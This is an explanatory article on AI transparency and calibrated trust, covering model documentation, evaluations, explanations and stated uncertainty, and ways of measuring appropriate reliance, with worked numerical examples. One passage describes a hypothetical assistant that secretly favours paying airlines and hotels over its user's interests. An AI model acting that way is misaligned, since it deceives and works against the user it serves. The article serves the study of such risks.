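# Transparency and calibrated trust in AI: documentation, evaluations, explanations and communicated uncertainty

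## What AI transparency is and who needs it

AI transparency means giving people information about an AI system that lets them understand it well enough for their purpose. The information may be documents about a model, published test results, explanations of particular answers, or statements of how likely an answer is to be right. Technology companies have often valued transparency as a way to build trust. Many researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, instead want it to produce calibrated trust, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves, and no more.

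What counts as "well enough" depends on who is asking. In November 2026 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, launched a chatbot that clinicians can question about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*). Suppose another hospital is considering a similar tool. A doctor deciding whether to act on its recommendation for a patient wants to know what evidence supports the recommendation and whether it accounts for the patient's failing kidneys. A purchasing manager choosing between products wants to know how often each one is wrong for patients like the hospital's, which specialties it handles badly, and whether staff can test it on local cases before the hospital buys it. A regulator, looking beyond any one patient or hospital, asks how far the software directs action on its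 own, how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, and how the manufacturer will notice if the supplier of the underlying model changes it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, raised all three of the regulator's questions in a discussion paper of August 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts had already linked disclosure to who needs the information and when in their joint guiding principles, the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles suggest detailed information when a hospital is deciding whether to acquire a device, on-screen warnings at high-risk steps, and notices when the device changes.

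The doctor and the buyer are also accountable for different things. The American Medical Association has assigned distinct responsibilities for clinical AI to physicians, developers and health-care organisations, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard between the software and the patient when much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control. On that view, a careful doctor cannot make up for a hospital buying the wrong tool, so the hospital needs its own information.

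### Language models and what people build on them

Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Older medical software might take in a scan and return a risk score, so a tester knew in advance what form the inputs and outputs would take. An LLM accepts any question in any wording and returns free text. It can answer the same question differently a second time, because the software often picks each next word partly at random. The developer can also update the model and may publish little about what changed. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency's concern that test methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI devices.

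*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) distinguishes three things a disclosure can describe. The base model is the result of the first, general round of training. An adapted model is a base model adjusted for a task, either by fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) or by prompting (giving it written instructions and examples, which leaves its parameters unchanged). The application is the product people use, which combines an adapted model with an interface and often a search engine, filters and links to other software.

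Several parties may adapt a model before it answers a question. For example, its creator fine-tunes it, a medical software firm fine-tunes it again on clinical text, and a doctor adapts it further through how she words her question. A test of the base model might help the software firm decide whether to build on it, but be irrelevant to an auditor who must check the finished product. An update to the base model can still alter the behaviour of every application that uses it, even if the application's developers changed nothing.

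Medical software firms often know little about the AI models in their products. Many of these models come from outside companies that disclose varying amounts about them, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted in its coverage of the FDA paper. The agency has suggested that model developers could file confidential information with it, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to the gel capsule around a drug, whose manufacturer may want to keep the recipe secret even though the regulator needs it to assess the drug. Such a file would make the model more transparent to the regulator, but not to doctors or buyers.

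### Functional and mechanistic understanding

"Transparency" has competing meanings even within AI research, and *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) collects several of them. In public policy, the word can mean telling consumers about their data in language they can understand, while researchers who care about reproducibility mean publishing enough for others to obtain the same performance. Liao and Vaughan work with *informational transparency*, which concerns what information about a model, or a system that uses it, its makers should disclose so that people can form an appropriate understanding. They acknowledge that transparency also has normative, relational and social sides. By their definition, a company that releases a thousand pages nobody can follow has achieved little transparency.

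Understanding of an AI system can be functional or mechanistic. *Functional understanding* is knowing what the system can do, including its purpose and limits. *Mechanistic understanding* is knowing how its parts and processes work. A doctor who has learned that a chatbot is good on drug interactions and poor on rare childhood diseases has functional understanding. If she also knows that it searches a library of articles and uses a language model to summarise the results, she has some mechanistic understanding, and can guess that it will do badly on topics that few of the articles cover.

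This information about the application is easy to disclose, but in 2023 Liao and Vaughan wrote that no technique gave a complete picture of the knowledge in a language model or of the reasoning behind its output.

People who build these systems use "transparency" in both senses. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with early builders of systems in which several language models work together. One took transparency to mean making clear what the system can and cannot do, which users often don't know. Others meant seeing exactly what each component was working on and what information it had, which they considered a tool for developers. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of public discussion of language models in health, finds that explanations of how the models work are neglected for the general public. Common disclosures warn that a system can make mistakes, but the study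 calls for more teaching of how language models differ from earlier technology and why the differences create risks.

People who receive information about an AI system already have a *mental model* of it, a picture of what it can do and how it works, which they use to predict what it will do next. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that many different mental models can exist for the same system. A good mental model is accurate and complete, but real ones tend to be neither. Liao and Vaughan list some of the reasons: people favour simple rules, confuse a system's parts, and often keep a mental model even when they know of evidence against it. Advertising and news coverage shape these mental models before any model card does. With language models, people may also confuse the base model with the application built on it, and so expect a product to do whatever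 they have read that the underlying model can do.

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example of how a mistaken idea of an AI system can cause harm. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list items that their version-control software should leave out of a project's shared record. A programmer might assume that a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files on its own, cannot read the listed items. If the assumption is false, passwords or customer data may go to an outside company without the programmer noticing. A warning that the agent "may make errors" would not correct this assumption, because the programmer is wrong about how the agent works.

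### Stakeholders and their decisions

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses, regulates or is affected by an AI system. Lists of stakeholders differ in their details. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses five classes from earlier work by Langer and colleagues: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. For language models, splitting developers into two groups is helpful because often one firm trains the model and another builds a product on it.

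| Stakeholder | A typical decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Is this model ready for release, and what needs fixing? | Failures found in testing, and their causes |
| Application developer | Which model should the product use, and how should the firm adapt it? | Strengths and limits on the task in question |
| Buyer or manager (deployer) | Should the organisation adopt the product, and for which work? | Performance under local conditions; plans for updates |
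| End-user | Should I act on this answer? | Grounds for the answer, and the chance that it is wrong |
| Affected person | Should I contest this decision, and how? | The part AI played, and the routes of appeal |
| Regulator or auditor | May the product be sold or stay in use, and on what conditions? | Evidence of risk, and records of changes |

One person can belong in several rows. A novelist who tests prompts to see what a model is good for is both adapting it and using it. A single use can also involve people in different rows. When a journalist drafts an article with a language model, the readers rely on the output too, and anyone the article describes is affected by it.

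AI transparency currently seems to serve the people who build AI systems better than those who use them. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, with accuracy and privacy as central goals. But only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The policymakers' figure calls for the most caution because the group is small and the researchers recruited many of its members through their own contacts, whereas they recruited end-users and builders mainly through a paid online panel. The survey also asked whether particular features, such as source citations or independent audits, were available in a tool the respondent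 used. It recorded what respondents believed, so existing documentation they had never come across could count as missing, which seems fair for a study of transparency.

### Liao and Vaughan's four approaches

In the summer of 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, Microsoft researchers Liao and Vaughan wrote the roadmap *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, which also appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. They thought transparency was largely missing from the debate about language models. They sorted the methods developed for smaller, more specialised models into four approaches and asked how far each would apply to large language models.

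*Model reporting* is structured documentation of what a model is for, how its makers trained it, how it performs and where it should not be used. The best-known format is the model card. Liao and Vaughan say reporting mainly supports functional understanding, although the parts about training data and development also give some information about the model's mechanism.

*Publishing evaluation results* means releasing the outcomes of tests run by the developer or an outsider on a bare model or a whole application. Model cards usually contain some results, but the roadmap treats evaluation separately because choosing what to test, and for whom, is much harder when a system has no fixed task. Test results serve functional understanding. They can show that a system fails on some kind of question without showing why.

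*Providing explanations* means describing why a system produced a certain output, or how it works in general. This approach is meant to give people a mechanistic understanding, but the explanations they want don't always serve that purpose. When Liao and collaborators asked people what they wanted explained about code-writing tools, they mostly wanted to know how to phrase better requests, which is closer to knowing what the tool can do than to understanding how it works.

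*Communicating uncertainty* means telling the user how likely an answer is to be wrong, with a number, a coloured highlight or a phrase such as "probably". The roadmap does not assign it to either kind of understanding. It fits most naturally as functional understanding of a single answer, since it helps the user decide whether to use the answer but doesn't explain how the system arrived at it.

Documents and test results describe a system in general, so they suit the purchasing manager, who makes one decision about thousands of future answers. The doctor has to decide about the particular answer in front of her, and good average performance is only a starting point for that. Explanations and statements of uncertainty can accompany that answer. Liao and Vaughan did not consider these four approaches exhaustive, and suggested, among other things, giving people ways to question a model with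 their own data.

### From disclosure to better outcomes

Liao and Vaughan write that end-users need a sufficiently accurate understanding to reach appropriate levels of trust and reliance, and that a disclosure should be judged by whether it helps people achieve the goal for which they sought it. They do not present this as a formal argument, but the conclusion that a disclosure helps someone achieve their goal depends on four premises.

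1. **Disclosure produces understanding.** People who receive information about a system end up with a more accurate mental model of it. This fails if they do not read the information, cannot follow it, or apply a fact about the base model to the application in front of them.
2. **Understanding makes trust track trustworthiness.** Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system while accepting the risk that it fails, and trustworthiness is how far the system does what the person depends on it to do. The link breaks if someone who could recite the system's limits still finds its fluent answers reassuring, or takes the existence of a disclosure as a reason for confidence.
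3. **Trust of that kind improves reliance.** Reliance is behaviour: acting on an output, whatever one's attitude. A doctor may have exactly the right degree of trust in a tool that is correct nine times in ten and still have no means of telling which answer is the tenth.
4. **Better reliance improves outcomes.** Patients recover more often, or programs contain fewer faults, because people follow the system at the right moments. This fails if the checking takes more time than it is worth, or if the result depends mostly on something other than the decision that the system informed.

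The argument applies best to end-users. A developer can use information to find a fault, a regulator to refuse an approval and a patient to lodge an appeal, whether or not it changes how much they trust the system. These reasons for disclosure would remain even if one of the later premises turned out to be false for users.

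## Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

The argument for informing end-users links trust, trustworthiness and reliance, but each can occur without the others.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude in which an operator expects a machine to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Her beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what she intends to do, and she carries out the intention if circumstances allow. She can therefore trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more work than it saves.

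People can also rely on machines they distrust. In January 1996, a Washington subway train failed to stop at a station in Maryland and hit a parked train, killing its operator. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) examines, among other things, the transit authority's decision to eliminate routine manual driving. Under a rule like that, operators rely on the automatic controls whether or not they trust them.

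People may distrust a system that deserves trust, and not use it. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. They also cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

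Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, factories and ships, but AI researchers now use their vocabulary too. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of publication patterns, reports that a quarter of its core articles cite them.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, which means relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Too little can lead to disuse, which means neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See took both terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often occur because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. About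 ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and an operator who learns to ignore the alarm will miss the real fault.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Imagine three doctors, Ana, Ben and Carla, who each use three diagnostic tools. A doctor's estimate of how often a tool will be right can serve as a proxy for trust in it, although trust is more than a forecast.

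| Tool's actual accuracy | Ana expects | Ben expects | Carla expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 35% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 75% |

Ben's average expectation is 75%, which matches the tools' average accuracy. But his trust rises by only 4 points as accuracy rises by 40, so his resolution is poor. Carla has perfect resolution but poor calibration, because she underestimates every tool's accuracy by 20 points. Suppose each doctor is right 70% of the time alone and uses a tool only if they expect it to do better. Ben will use the 55% tool, which is misuse, and Carla will refuse the 75% tool, which is disuse, while Ana will make neither mistake.

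Lee and See report studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with a system's capability and other people's changed relatively little. A general inclination to trust machines doesn't seem to prevent this adjustment. In a 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people with this inclination may be better at adjusting their trust, but they leave this as a possibility for further research.

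*Specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust varies between a system's functions and over time. With high functional specificity, a doctor whose chatbot is better at drug interactions than at rare childhood diseases trusts its answers about drug interactions more. With high temporal specificity, her trust also responds to momentary changes, such as a failed search or a patient unlike any in the developer's tests. With low specificity, she has a single level of trust for the whole system and revises it only over the long run.

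### Contracts and the intervention test

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that trust is always trust *to do something*. They call that something a contract, which may be explicit or assumed. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she perceives it as able to and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, which requires that she sees some risk.

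A loan officer who uses an AI credit score, for instance, risks lending to someone who will default. Her contract with the system is that its scores predict repayment. An applicant's contract might be that it doesn't discriminate by race, and the system could meet either contract without meeting the other. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want developers to state which contracts their models maintain, so that users don't assume ones the developer never intended.

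Trust is *warranted*, on their account, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This suggests an experiment:

1. Measure how much a person trusts the system.
2. Change how trustworthy the system really is, for example by damaging it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted. The same applies to distrust, which is good when the system's failings cause it.

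A change in a system can affect someone's trust only if she has some way of noticing it. Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways. She may see the system's reasoning and find that it matches her idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Or she may go by outward signs, such as test results, a track record or an expert's opinion. Any of these can mislead her. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people tended to respond to an alarm more slowly after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this tendency, even though the alarm had not improved.

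### The right level of trust for a bad reason

Suppose richer developers tend to make both better models and more polished interfaces. A doctor who judges diagnostic tools by their interfaces might then trust each one exactly as much as it deserves, with excellent calibration and resolution. But if a supplier replaced the best tool's model with a worse one and kept the interface, her trust would not change. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example to explain unwarranted trust. A large budget can improve both the interface and the model, but a good interface doesn't make the predictions correct.

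A chatbot's fluency is a similarly poor reason for trust. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that conversational systems tend to produce believable text even when it is nonsensical or untrue. A reader who judges by style will trust the false answers about as much as the true ones.

Trust based on a brand is harder to judge. If a company earned its reputation by making accurate products, the products' trustworthiness partly causes customers' trust, and customers would eventually lose that trust if the products got worse. But they could receive bad advice for months before that happened. Whether such trust passes the intervention test depends on how long the experimenter waits before measuring it again, so it makes more sense to ask how strongly and quickly trust responds than to call it warranted or unwarranted.

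Trust can also have a good cause but be at the wrong level. If Carla's expectations fall whenever a tool gets worse, her trust is warranted, but it is still 20 points too low. Jacovi and colleagues treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as equivalent, which Carla's case seems to contradict. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about someone whose trust is low in a nearly perfect system and only slightly higher in a perfect one.

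### Right on average, wrong case by case

The doctor who has the right degree of trust in a tool that is correct nine times in ten has calibrated trust. Her trust is also warranted if it would fall when the tool's accuracy fell. But she lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell the tool's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Lee and See's nearest term is temporal specificity, which her trust lacks because it doesn't change with the circumstances that make the tool fail.

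Jacovi and colleagues show how useful it can be to know when a model is likely to be right, using the example of a yes-or-no classifier that is right only half the time. Suppose it is right on 90% of one kind of case and 10% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. A user who can tell them apart can accept its answers for the first kind and reverse them for the second. She will then be right 90% of the time, although the classifier's accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct is a matter of having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes.

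The intervention test can therefore give different results for the same person. Changing the tool's overall accuracy may change the doctor's trust, while changing a single answer from right to wrong may not.

### Good at one task and bad at the next

Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman on his word processor. He is sure that it will handle a simple document and equally sure that it will crash on a long one or one with many high-resolution images. Every software upgrade also makes him wary of functions he used to trust. His attitude is reasonable, but no single level of trust describes it. Functional specificity describes it well, as does a set of contracts, one for each job.

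The contract account is awkward to apply here because a system may keep what looks like the same contract in one context and break it in another. Given the same instruction, a model that classifies medical samples can do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with unusual features. Hoffman at least knows that his document is long, but a doctor may not know which features of a sample were rare in the training data. The problem is greater with a language model, since users can ask about anything and no developer could list every contract in advance.

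### What people trust when they trust "the AI"

A doctor who says that she trusts her hospital's chatbot may mean the company that sells it, the language model inside it, the finished application, or the answer on her screen. Lee and See place the objects of trust on a scale of detail, from whole institutions down to one mode of one controller. Research on trust between people has found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. Employees' trust in a supervisor, for example, depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether they think it is fair and supports them.

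Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that the information to display depends on whether people need to trust the system as a whole, a function or a part of a function. For instance, good test results for a language model support trust in the model more than in an application built on it or in any one answer. Manzini and colleagues add that when one company makes a model and another turns it into a product, users may trust or distrust each company separately.

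Jacovi and colleagues class trust in a company as trust between people and don't apply their test to it. Someone who is able and willing to keep a promise can still fail for outside reasons, such as catching a cold, so it is harder to judge whether a person was trustworthy than whether software was.

### Competence and good intentions

Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine: its *performance* (what it does), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in people. Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, distinguish *competence* (having the skills to do the job) from *alignment* (being in line with the user's values and interests). Users can have expectations of both kinds about an AI assistant and its developer.

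Competence and alignment call for different evidence because a system can have either without the other. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. A test of whether it completes bookings correctly would not reveal this. An auditor could compare its choices with the alternatives it passed over, but the developer's commercial agreements would be more direct evidence. Test results on similar tasks are a natural starting point for judging competence, but to judge alignment, Manzini and colleagues would also look at how the company is run and what outside bodies can check, partly because users can't easily find out what an assistant optimises for.

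Strictly speaking, these intentions belong to people. *Keep Trusting* recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, has called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. There are at least two replies. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions but say that it embodies those of its designers. *Caveat usor* (2023) argues that trust takes several forms, one of which is to stop questioning whether a person or object is doing its job. People can certainly trust machines in that way.

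People can also form a view of a machine's purpose before they see it work. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started out with a high level of faith in it. A document can evidently produce this kind of trust without offering any evidence of performance.

Earlier research cited in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) also found that users put more trust in AI agents whose values seemed similar to their own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and gave each of them three AI advisors, which matched the person's values in their recommendations, their reasons or both. After seeing the advisors respond to eight everyday dilemmas, participants chose which advisor, if any, they would use for new tasks. They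 rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about which advisor could act for them. Many people would apparently ask an advisor with similar values for its opinion but not let it act. The tasks were hypothetical, so the study measured willingness to rely on an advisor, not actual reliance.

### One notion of appropriate trust or several

Researchers use "appropriate trust" for several of these ideas. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. The most common terms were "calibrated trust" (16 papers), "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6). Researchers often used such terms interchangeably but defined them differently.

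The definitions can lead to different judgments of the same person. The doctor from the earlier example correctly believes that her tool is right 90% of the time and follows all its answers. Some of the papers define appropriate trust as a match between perceived and actual performance, so her trust is entirely appropriate. One paper defines it as the share of tasks on which a person uses the model's prediction when it is correct and doesn't when it is wrong, which gives her 90%. Another requires justified beliefs about the system, so the judgment would depend on her reasons. Unlike the others, the definition based on correct decisions barely concerns trust. If using a prediction simply means agreeing with it, a specialist who already knew every answer would score 100% without trusting the tool at all.

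Mehrotra and colleagues sort the terms by whether they describe beliefs, intentions or actions. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. They expect warranted trust to be appropriate in most cases, but accept that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. This convention is sensible, but the other notions are still needed. Calibrated trust in a product's average performance is very useful to a purchasing manager. A hospital whose supplier keeps updating the model also needs its staff's trust to respond to the changes, and a doctor there needs to know which answers to doubt.

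Researchers have not settled whether trust can be measured on a single scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the field's most common trust questionnaire. The answers fit acceptably only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate quantities rather than two ends of one scale. Part of the split may come from the questionnaire's wording, which is positive for trust items and negative for distrust items. But if the result holds, a person can be both hopeful and wary about the same system, and a single trust score would hide this.

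Comparing trust with trustworthiness also requires someone to establish how trustworthy the system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, consider this impossible for many real decisions because nobody can know the right answer.

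## How researchers measure whether reliance is appropriate

Researchers mostly have to ask people about their trust, but they can observe reliance directly. They still have to decide what behaviour counts as relying on an AI system and when that reliance is appropriate.

### Answer, advice, answer again

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The design comes from research on human advice, in which psychologists call the person deciding the "judge" and the person advising the "advisor". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical version online with 200 people. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's verdict on the screen. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that most influenced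 its verdict. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision.

Comparing a participant's first and final answers shows what the advice changed. If she answers "fake", sees that the program gave the same answer and then repeats hers, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the program or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, which leaves four outcomes.

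| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The simplest measures don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her answer to the AI's. Someone who always switches scores 100% on both, no matter how accurate the AI is.

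Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take correctness into account:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Perfect reliance would mean scoring 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will achieve this in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

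RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Someone who follows the AI in a random 30% of disagreements should expect a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. In a yes-or-no task, the two figures will add up to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, however often they follow the AI. Only a higher total is evidence that people can tell the difference. Participants who saw no highlighted words had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people who ignored most of the advice, good or bad, would have produced almost the same figures. With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

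Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's also changes the task. They may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. Many AI products show their answer immediately. Researchers can do the same, but then they don't know what the person would have answered alone.

The two-step design has nevertheless become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions (16 studies), followed by over-reliance (13), RAIR (10) and RSR (9). The studies don't all define over-reliance the same way. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice has over-relied,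 even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, a case Schemmer and colleagues would not count.

A single combined score can also be misleading, because when advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more tends to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

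### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting words changed how often people accepted correct advice but hardly affected their trust, which averaged 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without. Participants who trusted the program more relied on it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their trust ratings did not measure how well they relied on it.

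Other experiments have found larger gaps between what people say about a system and how they use it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between what people said about relying on a system and how often they followed it, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about the AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. The study attributes this partly to social barriers that make human experts harder to consult.

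One reason for the gap is that reliance depends on the alternatives. A person with a low opinion of a tool may have an even lower opinion of her own ability, or no time to work out the answer herself. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser, but to whom the adviser's advice still seems the best option. Another reason is that people filling in a questionnaire usually give one judgment of the whole system after many separate decisions. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

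Questionnaires are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when researchers manipulated a system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Such a scale suits research on whether trust is calibrated. But according to the review, a high or low score cannot show that a person has good judgment.

### Guo and colleagues' framework

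RAIR and RSR score each decision in hindsight. A doctor who follows a tool that is right 95% of the time in cases like hers has made a sensible choice, but if the tool is wrong this time, the measures count her choice as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance in hindsight also leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to be following the advice too little. Yet several such experiments found that most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

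Their alternative compares real people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and must choose between the two answers. She knows how likely each is to be right in cases like this one, but not which is right this time. The analysis has five steps.

1. **Find the reliance level.** This is the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own: $\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$, where $a$ is her final answer, $y^{AI}$ the AI's and $y^{H}$ the one she gave alone.
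2. **Calculate the rational baseline.** This is the better of two expected scores, one from always following the AI and the other from always keeping the person's answer.
3. **Calculate the rational benchmark, $R$.** This is what the rational decision-maker would expect to score by choosing case by case. The rate at which she follows the AI is the *appropriate reliance level*. A person who follows it more often over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies. The gap between benchmark and baseline, $\Delta$, is the most that anyone can gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.
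4. **Restrict the rational decision-maker to the person's reliance level.** She must now follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can still pick the cases in which its advantage is greatest. Her expected score is $R^{m}$.
5. **Divide the person's shortfall in two.** If the person's own expected score is $B$, the *reliance loss* is $(R - R^{m})/\Delta$ and the *discrimination loss* is $(R^{m} - B)/\Delta$. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

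Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points or money because a person's reliance level can be far from the ideal without reducing what she earns. If she and the AI are both guessing, she does equally badly at every reliance level.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI tool disagree about 40 scans, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The tool is right on 18 of the 20 clear scans and 8 of the 20 unclear ones. The doctor follows the tool on 15 scans of each kind, and within each kind, her choices are unrelated to whether the tool is right.

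On the clear scans, her expected score is 15 × 0.9 where she follows the tool plus 5 × 0.1 where she doesn't, or 14. On the unclear scans, it is 15 × 0.4 plus 5 × 0.6, or 9. Her expected total is 23, which the table compares with the totals for other policies.

| Policy | Clear scans: follows AI | Unclear scans: follows AI | Reliance level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 14 |
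| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 20 | 20 | 100% | 26 |
| Best policy (benchmark) | 20 | 0 | 50% | 30 |
| What the doctor does | 15 | 15 | 75% | 23 |
| Best policy at her reliance level | 20 | 10 | 75% | 28 |

She falls 7 points short of the benchmark. Two of those points are reliance loss, because even a perfect judge of the scans could score only 28 at her reliance level. The other 5 are discrimination loss. Dividing each by the available gain of 4 gives a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 1.25.

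Because the doctor over-relies on the tool, a hospital might give her a general warning about its mistakes. Suppose she then follows the tool for only 10 scans of each kind. Her reliance is now at the appropriate level, 50%, so her reliance loss is zero. But her expected score has fallen from 23 to 20, because she rejects more good advice on the clear scans. If she learned to use the clarity of the scan instead, she could score 28 while still following the tool for half the scans. If she could never learn that, her best option would be to follow it every time and score 26. Lowering her trust for all scans would not repair most of her original loss, and in this example it would add to it.

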